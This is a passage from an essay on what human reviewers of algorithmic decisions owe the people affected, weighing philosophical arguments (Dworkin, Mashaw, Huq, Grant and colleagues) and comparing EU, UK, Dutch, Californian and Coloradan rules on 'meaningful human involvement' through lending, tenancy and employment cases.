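A better reply is that force matters because people cannot escape it, and some private decisions are almost as hard to escape, as the tenant would find when the next landlord screened her. The duty would then be strong for a large landlord in a tight market and weak for one of 20 lenders that all use different methods. This reply needs a premise that Brennan does not supply, that having no real alternative is morally similar to being forced. That seems right for housing. Brennan's doctor also cannot force the drug on anyone and still acts wrongly, but a doctor, unlike a lender, has agreed to look after the patient.

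### How much accuracy anyone can demand

Even if reviewers owe people competence, careful review costs money, and someone has to decide how much is enough. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considers this problem for trials in "Principle, Policy, Procedure", a chapter of *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He asks us to suppose that juries of 25 would be slightly more accurate than juries of 12 but would make trials much longer and more expensive. If innocent people had a right to the most accurate procedure at any cost, every trial with 12 jurors would be unjust, and a state could not improve its roads as long as more spending could make its trials more accurate. Dworkin concludes that nobody has such a right. For the same reason, Paul could not demand three independent reviewers and an interview.

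Dworkin also rejects the opposite view, that people have no procedural rights. He imagines a society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its trial procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He finds this inconsistent because, by refusing to frame anyone even when it would be useful, the society accepts that unjust punishment does a special kind of harm, which he calls moral harm. He distinguishes it from bare harm, which consists of pain, frustration and loss. If a state executes an old and very sick person for a treason he did not commit, the bare harm may be small but the moral harm enormous. A calculation that counts only suffering and money leaves out the moral harm.

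His own position lies between these extremes. He holds that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and a right to consistency, which requires those procedures to treat this risk as seriously as the rest of the community's law does. Neither is a right to a fixed level of accuracy. An authority that rejects a free safeguard shows that it gives the risk almost no weight, even if the safeguard would help only slightly, but it may take the risk very seriously and still reject a safeguard that is ruinously expensive.

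It would have taken a few minutes to look through Paul's file, and a lender that will not spend even that seems to care very little whether it refuses people wrongly. The consistency test may be easier to apply, because an applicant can use it without knowing how much care a good review takes. If the lender's reviewers spend 20 minutes on each approval, where a mistake costs the lender money, and 20 seconds on each refusal, where a mistake mostly hurts the applicant, the applicant can object to the difference. This stretches Dworkin's idea somewhat, since he was comparing parts of a legal system and not the habits of one firm.

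But moral harm, as Dworkin describes it, usually depends on the person having been entitled to something, which is an important limit on applying his argument to loans and leases. Nobody has a right to stop the government from building a highway, so a mistaken decision to build one causes only bare harm. Once Congress has decided who should receive social security benefits, however, those people have a right to them. Stopping their benefits by mistake is an injustice, which Dworkin thinks a court must count when it weighs the cost of extra procedure. A loan applicant is more like someone who lives near the planned highway, because if the lender was free to refuse her anyway, a mistaken refusal takes away nothing she was entitled to.

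If the law gives applicants a right against discrimination, however, a reviewer who passes on a discriminatory recommendation causes moral harm. Dworkin also allows that falsely thinking someone has a particular failing can be a moral harm. A tenant who loses her flat because of a stranger's eviction record suffers that harm, whether or not she had a right to renew.

Dworkin has another reason for accepting imperfect trials, but it does not apply to deployers. He thinks a majority may fairly choose a cheaper and riskier procedure if everyone is about equally likely to face the risk and to share the savings. When a lender hurries its reviewers, it keeps the savings and the applicants bear the risk. A benefits agency comes closer to meeting this condition because the savings go to the public, but many of the voters who benefit never expect to make a claim.

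At the end of the chapter, Dworkin turns to a case very like Paul's. A state punishes someone without a trial when everyone is certain that he is guilty. This still seems unjust, even though there was no risk of error. Dworkin does not fully explain why, but he suggests that it has to do with officials reaching a conclusion to the person's moral discredit without hearing him. If that is right, the content of the decision matters. Finding that Paul cannot afford the repayments does not criticise his character, but finding that he committed fraud would. An official who approves a finding of fraud without reading it may wrong even a claimant who did commit fraud.

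### Dignity and the chance to be heard

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law who also made a case for quality control, tried to explain such intuitions in terms of dignity. He complained that courts treated procedure only as a way to get accurate results. In a 1981 article quoted in Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he wrote that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". On this view, a hearing has value to the person even when it doesn't change the decision.

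Mashaw's argument gives Paul less than one might expect. The lender did not hear Nina either, since the employee who read her file never spoke to her. The argument supports giving people a chance to respond, and it supports careful reading only when they have responded. If the lender asks Paul about a missed payment and he sends a page about his illness, someone has to read it. Asking him and then ignoring his answer is arguably more insulting than never asking.

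Dworkin was unconvinced by a similar argument from the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who had written that to be a person and not a thing is "at least to be consulted about what is done with one". Dworkin replied that if people dislike faceless decisions, their dislike is a bare harm, which an ordinary cost-benefit calculation can include. He thought it took a further argument to show that such decisions are also unjust, and that statements about treating people as people are at best the conclusions of such an argument.

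Huq also has doubts, and points to a survey of US Supreme Court opinions which found that the justices used "dignity" in five different senses. He thinks the right to counsel, which looks like a clear example of a right to take part in one's own case, mainly protects the choice of a representative, because most defendants use it to have a lawyer speak for them. This is rather weak evidence against Mashaw, because the lawyer still speaks for the defendant and the court still has to listen. Huq admits that he has no complete answer to one version of the argument, which holds that a state can claim citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part in decisions about them.

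### Judges who could be judged

Another argument for human judgement is that a juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant before other jurors next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility. In their view, it makes jurors aware that they might have been in the defendant's place, and it makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine cannot be a defendant, so its judgement lacks role-reversibility however accurate it is.

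In a follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that no one can automate it even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end could be restraint. A human judge may be less tempted to abuse a power that others could use against her, but a machine might not have that temptation at all.

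Role-reversibility varies among reviewers. An employee in a leasing office may well rent a home, but a contractor who checks a country's benefit claims from abroad will probably never make one there. Even a fully human decision can lack role-reversibility. A US immigration judge, for example, is very unlikely ever to apply for asylum. Role-reversibility also does no good if the reviewer never thinks about the case. Paul's reviewer may have been refused a loan himself last year, but he still clicked through 40 files before lunch.

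The argument therefore supports attention from a human who could plausibly be in the recipient's position and who has enough authority to show mercy, which an employee whose manager forbids overrides does not have. The argument gives little support to a duty of accuracy, and it can conflict with equal treatment, because reviewers may be merciful to some people but not others, as Green's evidence on US judges suggests. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also had public power in mind. Jury service may be a way for citizens to govern themselves, but a lender's customers have no part in governing the lender.

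### What reviewers owe to the person in front of them

The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl come closest to describing what a reviewer should do. In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), they imagine a judge who decides whether to grant bail by flipping a coin and openly admits it. The defendant knows exactly how she decided, but she has still wronged him. They conclude that she owed him "due consideration", which means deciding by a method that responds properly to his moral claims.

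Due consideration includes getting the facts right. A court that knowingly used random risk scores when accurate ones were available would wrong a harmless defendant it detained as a result. But accuracy on average is not enough. In another of their examples, a defendant with a long criminal record gets a high score from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. COMPAS cannot take this into account. A judge who ignored the testimony would treat him unfairly, even if the tool's scores were highly accurate across the population.

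This example applies almost directly to reviewers. They should consider readily available evidence that could help the recipient, especially if the machine could not use it. A reviewer only has to notice the neurologist's letter, or the court record showing that someone else was evicted.

Due consideration also requires decision-makers to set some evidence aside. An employer should not count an applicant's race against her, even if race were statistically related to job performance. The same often applies to close substitutes for such traits. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A reviewer who sees only a final score cannot tell whether such evidence affected it, so even a fair-minded reviewer can pass on an unfair recommendation.

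Some claims have nothing to do with predictions. If an employer has promised a new post to an employee, the promise counts in her favour, although it is no evidence of how well she would do the job. Similarly, a tenant has a claim if her landlord told her she could stay, and no screening firm would have that conversation in its data.

Grant and colleagues' most unusual claim is that some decisions have to be made by a human. They imagine computer models that perfectly predict how each juror would vote, using the same rules of reasoning as the juror. The court selects a jury in the usual way, then sends everyone home while the models decide the case. The verdicts would be the same, but Grant and colleagues think something would be missing, because no fellow citizen would have weighed the defendant's claims and taken responsibility for the result. They call what is missing "agential consideration"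 and believe that only a full moral agent can give it.

On one view, a human who accepts a machine's recommendation without further thought does not give a good review, and the process is not meaningfully different from one with no human in it. A judge who looks at a score and then carefully examines the defendant's circumstances does give a good review. This view offers little guidance on the cases in between, which are probably the most common, such as an employee who skims each file for 90 seconds.

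If the lender owed Paul agential consideration, it wronged him even though the result was correct, but I doubt the lender owed him this. Grant and colleagues' other examples include soldiers, political representatives, financial advisers and people who make medical decisions for an unconscious partner. Nearly all of them exercise public power or have a special responsibility for the other person. A lender dealing with a stranger has neither, and few people think an online shop wrongs them when its software declines their card. The intuition about juries may depend on their special features, including a legal right to be tried by one's peers, which Grant and colleagues accept is part of the explanation.

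The duty to consider helpful evidence is easier to extend, because it does not depend on any special relationship. Paul could complain that nobody would have noticed a helpful document if he had sent one. But Grant and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh all these duties, and that simple statistical models, whose workings people can inspect, often predict better than human experts. Where only prediction matters, their argument may favour such a model over an unaided human.

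Due consideration does not necessarily include an explanation either. Grant and colleagues suggest that employers may have no moral duty to explain how they choose whom to hire. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is sceptical of a right to explanation because the explanations people have reason to want are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. She considers judging those systems by their outcomes instead. The difficulty is much smaller with a human reviewer who has read the file, since she can at least say what persuaded her. The only reason Paul's reviewer could honestly give is the machine's recommendation.

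### A right to a better machine instead

Huq mainly criticises the right to have a human decide at all. He writes about tasks that state officials perform in large numbers and that past data can help to predict, such as bail and welfare decisions. Humans design the machines and choose their data, so almost every automated decision involves a human somewhere. Huq therefore argues that the right would mean something only if it required human judgement after the machine has classified the person, which is the stage at which a reviewer acts.

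Huq finds no general justification for such a right. Machines often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than humans doing the same task. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The humans who took over found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq takes seriously the concern that a machine's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group than another, but humans can distribute their errors just as unequally while making more of them.

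Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predicted rates match the real ones. Of the borrowers it gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% should default. Huq evidently wants more than this, since he expects that the right would also deal with due process, privacy and discrimination.

His accuracy argument is a strong one against replacing a good machine with a human, but a partly automated decision uses both. A human who is less accurate than the machine when working alone can still correct some of its errors, as Reviewer A did. So the accuracy argument does not rule out a right to a good review, but limits it to reviewers who correct more errors than they add.

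Calibration also does not guarantee the right decision in any one case. A well-calibrated system can still confuse a tenant with a stranger who shares her name. What is best overall may not be best for her. Similarly, a wrongly refused applicant would rather have Reviewer C, who reverses decisions at random, than a reviewer who upholds every decision. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

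Huq could reply that the law cannot count on conscientious people, and the experiments on automation bias support him. A right to a human reviewer would do very little for people like Catherine Taylor if they got Paul's reviewer. But this is a reason to demand better reviewers as well as better machines, and a deployer can owe people both. Accuracy also does not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who want humans to keep making some decisions even if machines become better by every measure.

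Governments have endorsed a right to human decision without settling this question. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all done so in some form. Together with others, they govern most of the world's population. The paper distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to keep machines out of certain kinds of decision entirely.

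The paper also warns that it is not always clear whether a decision is "human" or "AI", and that hybrid decision-makers will make this harder. In Paul's case, an employee made the final decision, so formally a human refused him. If Paul contested the decision, he might get another employee who does not open the file. If he opted out, a human would decide alone, perhaps less accurately than the machine. A complete ban on machines would have the same drawback for everyone, including people who would have preferred the machine. Each of these rights determines whether a human takes part, but a recipient also needs that person to do the job well.

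### Which duties the arguments support

The arguments support different duties, and they give different answers about Paul.

| Argument | Duties it mainly supports | Did the lender wrong Paul? | Does it reach private firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (Brennan) | Accuracy and attention in each case | Yes, if proper review would have made the decision safer and he had no real alternative | Only with an extra premise about dependence |
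| Weighing moral harm (Dworkin) | Equal treatment, and accuracy at a reasonable cost | Probably not, as he had no right to a loan | Mainly where the law gives people an entitlement |
| Dignity (Mashaw) | Attention to what the person says | Only if he said something and nobody read it | Uncertain |
| Role-reversibility (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Attention from a human who could be in his place | Probably not, as the lender holds no public power | Weakly |
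| Due consideration (Grant and colleagues) | Attention, accuracy and equal treatment | Yes, if lenders owe agential consideration | Fairly well for evidence, less clearly for human judgement |
| Calibrated machine (Huq) | Accuracy and equal treatment | No | Huq discusses only the state |

None of them leads directly to a duty to give reasons. Mashaw was concerned with the recipient's chance to explain herself, which is different from the deployer's duty to explain its decision. The best case for such a duty is probably indirect. Recipients cannot watch the review, so unless the reviewer says what she relied on, they cannot tell whether she paid attention or treated them like other applicants.

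Attention and accuracy can also conflict. If the machine is so accurate that Reviewer A's false overrides outnumber her corrections, accuracy is a reason to take her off the job, while attention is a reason to have her read every file. A deployer could reduce this conflict by having her look for evidence the machine did not have and override only when she finds some. She would then miss errors the machine made with complete data, but she would overturn far fewer correct decisions.

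Someone like a benefits claimant who has sent in a document the machine cannot use has the strongest case for a right to a good review. The law entitles her to the benefit if she qualifies, she cannot get it anywhere else, and a good review only requires a human to read what she sent. An official who stamps her refusal without reading it wrongs her on almost any of these views. Paul's claim is much weaker, because he had no right to the loan, could have gone to another lender and had nothing in his file that would have helped him. His best complaint is that the lender exposed him to a risk of error that a few minutes of reading could have reduced. How serious that is depends mostly on how often the machine is wrong.

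## When a human's part in a decision counts in law

A person may have a strong moral claim to a good review but no legal claim to one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people special protection only against decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a deployer can sometimes avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

### The word "solely" and the gap it leaves

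*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this limit to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other kinds of decision, and the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept it.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if a machine alone makes a decision about someone that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A deployer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

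Suppose the tenant with the score of 52 lives in Amsterdam, and a stranger's eviction record has lowered her score. If the landlord's software refuses the renewal without human involvement, Article 22 applies. If an employee skims the screening report for 90 seconds, misses the mix-up and confirms the recommendation, the article probably does not apply. She loses the flat because of the same error, but would have fewer rights than if nobody had looked at her case. She could still use the GDPR's general rights to see and correct her data, but Article 22 would not oblige the landlord to have a human reconsider the refusal.

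This rule has some merit. If a human has already examined the case properly, the recipient has received much of what Article 22 would give her, and a second review may cost a lot and add little. The rule also gives deployers a reason to involve people. But it rewards any human involvement that counts in law, so its value depends on how much the law requires of the reviewer.

EU regulators wrote in 2017 guidelines that a deployer cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to review it and consider all the relevant data. A decision that receives only a nominal review therefore still counts as solely automated. This helps a tenant if somebody can prove that the reviewer never opened her file, but it helps much less if the reviewer opened the file and assessed it badly.

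Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why it is not enough that the process needs a human. They call a human "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if it runs by itself but she can step in. The leasing employee is in the loop if no refusal can go out until he clicks, however routine the click is. Paul's reviewer, who confirmed 41 recommendations without opening a file, was necessary to each of those decisions. For Baum and Laux, whether a human judges independently of the machine or through it is a separate question, and a reviewer's value as a check often depends on the answer.

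### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, two companies whose apps assign rides. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged the drivers, that a risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, and that at least two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

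The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than purely symbolic, and noted that Uber had not explained their qualifications and knowledge. The drivers could therefore demand an explanation of the automated decisions.

Uber lost because it could not show what its employees in Kraków had contributed. The court did not establish that any of them had been careless. Requiring that proof from Uber seems fair, since Uber had the records and the drivers could not see the work. But under the court's reasoning, if Uber had proved that trained employees examined each file and had the power to disagree with the software, the drivers would probably have lost the protection of Article 22, even if the employees had got the facts wrong.

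The other cases were mainly about information. The court required Ola to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used for drivers. Uber had to explain how its software set fares and matched drivers with passengers. Apps make such decisions too often for anyone to plausibly have reviewed each one, so the drivers did not have to argue about how good a review had been.

The same was true of a much larger case in 2026. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that it would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained, and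 the incidents occurred from 2018 to 2022.

Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently shut out some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch data protection authority (AP), attributes the finding against Uber to the complete absence of human intervention. Uber says that its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed. Because the AP found that no human took part, it did not have to decide how good a human review must be. A company in Uber's position could have made the regulator's task much harder by paying people to approve the software's decisions without examining them.

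### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A deployer can also argue that the machine's output is not the decision. This was the issue in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, supplied a score for her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

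The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan.

The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant's right to an explanation of an automated decision would not have applied to SCHUFA. The lender would have owed her an explanation but would generally not have known how the score worked.

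The ruling places the decision before the lender's employee has done anything. A screening firm therefore cannot rely on the mere presence of a reviewer at the landlord's office. If the landlord follows the firm's recommendations almost automatically, as TechEquity's survey suggests many US landlords do, a tenant in the EU may have a claim against the firm. That claim is useful because the firm knows how it calculated the score, but a corrected score does not oblige the landlord to renew the lease.

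It is less clear how a court should recognise strong reliance, because a low override rate can mean either that employees defer to the score or that the score is usually right. A court would need to know how the employees work, or at least what they do when the score is wrong.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Regulators and the court in SCHUFA had read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The proposal would instead list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a deployer rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. Rijo describes the proposal as an attempt to change the regulators' reading, and in October 2026 still gave the existing wording as the law. The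 proposal would keep the word "solely", so it would not help the tenant whose reviewer skimmed her report.

### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These allow most solely automated decisions, but the deployer must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

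The UK's Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This makes the requirement for meaningful involvement firmer than in the EU, where it comes from guidelines rather than statute. The UK statute does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts.

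The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains parallel rules for law enforcement, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. Under these rules, an authority may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. An authority that rubber-stamps this reconsideration breaks the law, whereas under the main test a rubber stamp only means that the decision still counts as solely automated.

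The ICO gives more detail in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. It lists five criteria for a reviewer:

- She assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
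- She takes into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because they would leave some people's cases unreviewed. The human must also act before the deployer applies the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated.

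Only a person's prior approval can take a decision outside the rules, so a landlord that relies on second reviews or on sample checks of finished cases would still have to provide the safeguards. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. These criteria are considerably better than a test that any human presence would satisfy, and most of them address known causes of poor review, such as the Polish advisers' lack of training and guidance.

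The last criterion is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the data behind the decision and does not mention evidence the machine lacked. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues her a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager does not ask her why she was late. If the data was accurate but incomplete, the manager could satisfy the ICO and still treat her unfairly.

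Deployers seem to overestimate their own reviews even by this standard. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, while the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so they do not represent employers in general, and firms with worse practices may have been less willing to talk to the regulator.

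The ICO's draft guidance is also provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice, which it does not expect to take effect before 2027. The code would matter more than the guidance because courts would have to take it into account.

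### The Dutch guidance and evidence outside the file

The approach of the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), is better suited to someone whose circumstances the algorithm has got wrong. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers the reviewer's own judgement, the design of the technology, the working process and the organisation's governance. The AP wants reviewers to be able to consider information that the algorithm did not use, including whatever the recipient provides. If they cannot, the AP warns, the decision could still count as solely automated.

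In another of the AP's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues. A reviewer might quickly notice that he had a dentist's appointment that day. In other examples, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud, and a person's address field is empty because the authorities are protecting her address. To correct any of these errors, a reviewer needs only access to the relevant fact and permission to act on it.

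This comes close to the duty to consider helpful evidence that Grant and colleagues defend. That duty would require the landlord to give its employee more than a score and to let him telephone the court about the eviction. But the AP wants limits on this freedom, because reviewers can be biased and people may find requests for more information intrusive. A deployer that told its employees to investigate every tenant's private life would give them more evidence but intrude on tenants' privacy.

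The AP also recognises that reviewers with formal authority may hesitate to use it. In its example, an employer's algorithm gives a candidate a 9 for leadership based on her writing style. The interviewer thinks she lacks leadership, but he begins to doubt his impression because he cannot explain it with the precision of a number. Experiments on automation bias suggest this worry is realistic, although the interviewer in this example might also be wrong about her.

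Pressure from the employer can also undermine the review. In another of the AP's examples, a company that assesses claims for insurers tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide in favor of policyholders too often. Under that instruction, even a well-trained reviewer with the whole file might be unable to give a claimant a fair hearing.

The AP offers these points as a tool for designing reviews, not as a checklist, and acknowledges that some will not suit every process. That suits an organisation trying in good faith to improve, but it is less useful to a tenant in a dispute, who needs to know which failures would mean the review does not count in law. Neither the British nor the Dutch draft sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a reviewer could have the right training, time and authority and still miss most of them.

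### California's definition of human involvement

California has put a shorter test into binding regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act, which apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the person who decides must:

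- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement is broader than the ICO's, because it extends to relevant information outside the machine's data. A leasing employee who receives only a score should fail it, since he has nothing else to analyse. How far a reviewer must go to find more information is less clear. A court record showing that the eviction was someone else's is certainly relevant, but it may not be in the file.

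If the human's involvement is insufficient, the business has to follow the rules on automated decisions. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* lists notices, a right to opt out and a right of access among them, and includes housing among the decisions covered. These duties do not apply if the involvement is sufficient, so California has the same gap as the GDPR, but a poor review is less likely to pass the test. A business that does not want to offer an opt-out has a reason to train its reviewers and give them the full file, but also a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

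### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies when a machine's output "materially influenced" an important decision, even if a human carefully reviewed the case. The decisions covered include those about home leases, jobs, loans, insurance and public benefits, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The recipient of such a decision has rights that include notice, correction of her data and, within limits, human review.

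Colorado's act covers a decision only if the AI tool's output is "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. It adds that most outputs will matter enough to be covered, because otherwise a company would have no reason to use the tool. This is persuasive for a landlord that pays for a score on every tenant, but less so for a tool that only summarises or translates documents, a use the act excludes.

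Influence is hard to prove. In August 2026, Colorado's Department of Law proposed two possible standards, each with a presumption that the deployer could rebut. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes the tougher standard, which presumed influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it or received data that it had screened, and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer could respond with evidence that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), the other standard would have made the presumption easier for companies to rebut.

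Companies objected to treating a reviewer's agreement with a score as a sign that the score influenced the decision. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing disagreed about what should happen when an independent reviewer reaches the same result as a score. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption. NetChoice, a technology trade association, wanted the act to apply only when the decision-maker had substantially relied on the output. One sign of such reliance would be that the outcome would plausibly have been different without the output.

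Their objection has some force. If the score is usually right, a careful reviewer will usually agree with it, so her agreement does not show that she deferred to it. A company would also have less reason to pay for good reviewers if it had the same duties whether they were excellent or useless.

But a test applied to each case separately can miss influence that is obvious across many cases. Suppose a screening firm recommends against renewing 100 leases. Employees who see the scores refuse 90 of the tenants. Without the scores, they would have refused only 60 of those 90. So 30 tenants lost their homes because of the scores, but nobody can tell which 30. Each of the 90 had a one in three chance of being among them, so if each had to prove that the score probably changed her result, all would fail. NetChoice's wording is less demanding, since a one in three chance might be enough to make a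 different outcome "plausible".

A presumption avoids this problem by covering all 90, though it also covers 60 who would have been refused anyway. That seems an acceptable drawback, because the act gives people information and a chance to challenge the decision, and does not require the landlord to renew their leases. The landlord is also the only party that could estimate the scores' effect, by hiding them from its employees in a random sample of cases and comparing the results.

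The rules Colorado adopted on 19 November kept a presumption that a system's output influenced the decision if the output is a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process" (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). To rebut the presumption, Staney explains, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. These criteria resemble the British and Californian ones, but the deployer has to prove they were met or treat the decision as covered.

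The rules may have no effect for a while because xAI, an AI company, has challenged the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the act, and that the state cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) goes further by requiring a review in some cases where a human already takes part. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers only the discipline and dismissal of workers. According to the National Law Review (2026), employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system in these decisions. If an employer "primarily relies" on a system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

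The human reviewer can check the output against the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This act requires an employer that relies heavily on an automated system to carry out a review and respect its result, whereas under Article 22 a reviewer's involvement can release the deployer from its duties. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer also has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

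The act does not define "primarily relies". A manager who weighs a productivity score, two complaints and a supervisor's opinion could honestly say that none of them was primary, even if he would never have considered dismissal without the score. Employers who want to avoid the duty will probably describe their decisions this way.

The duty to corroborate also has a weakness. It requires the reviewer to look for support rather than for mistakes, and the act allows her to look only at the data the machine used. Suppose a system gives a driver a low rating because it has mixed up his customer complaints with a colleague's. To a reviewer who opens the same data, the complaints will seem to support the rating. She would discover the mistake only if she compared them with his shifts or spoke to him, which the act allows but, on this description, does not require.

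The act does not protect the tenant, but it could protect the leasing employee who confirmed the decision to refuse her a lease. If the landlord's software scored him as too slow, the landlord could dismiss him only if a human had first corroborated the score or the landlord had relied mainly on something else. If the same rule covered leases, his click would not satisfy it, because he confirmed the refusal without corroborating it.

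### The refused renewal under each law

The tenant's rights therefore depend on where she lives and on what the employee did. Suppose again that a stranger's eviction record lowered her score. The table shows whether the rules on automated decisions, leaving tenancy law aside, would probably apply if she lived in Amsterdam, Manchester, Los Angeles or Denver. In the last column, the employee reads the whole report and calls the court, but a clerk confirms the wrong person's record.

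| Law | No human looks | Employee clicks without opening the report | Employee skims the report and misses the mix-up | Employee checks carefully but is misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (Amsterdam) | Yes | Yes | Probably not for the landlord, perhaps for the screening firm | No for the landlord |
| UK GDPR (Manchester) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
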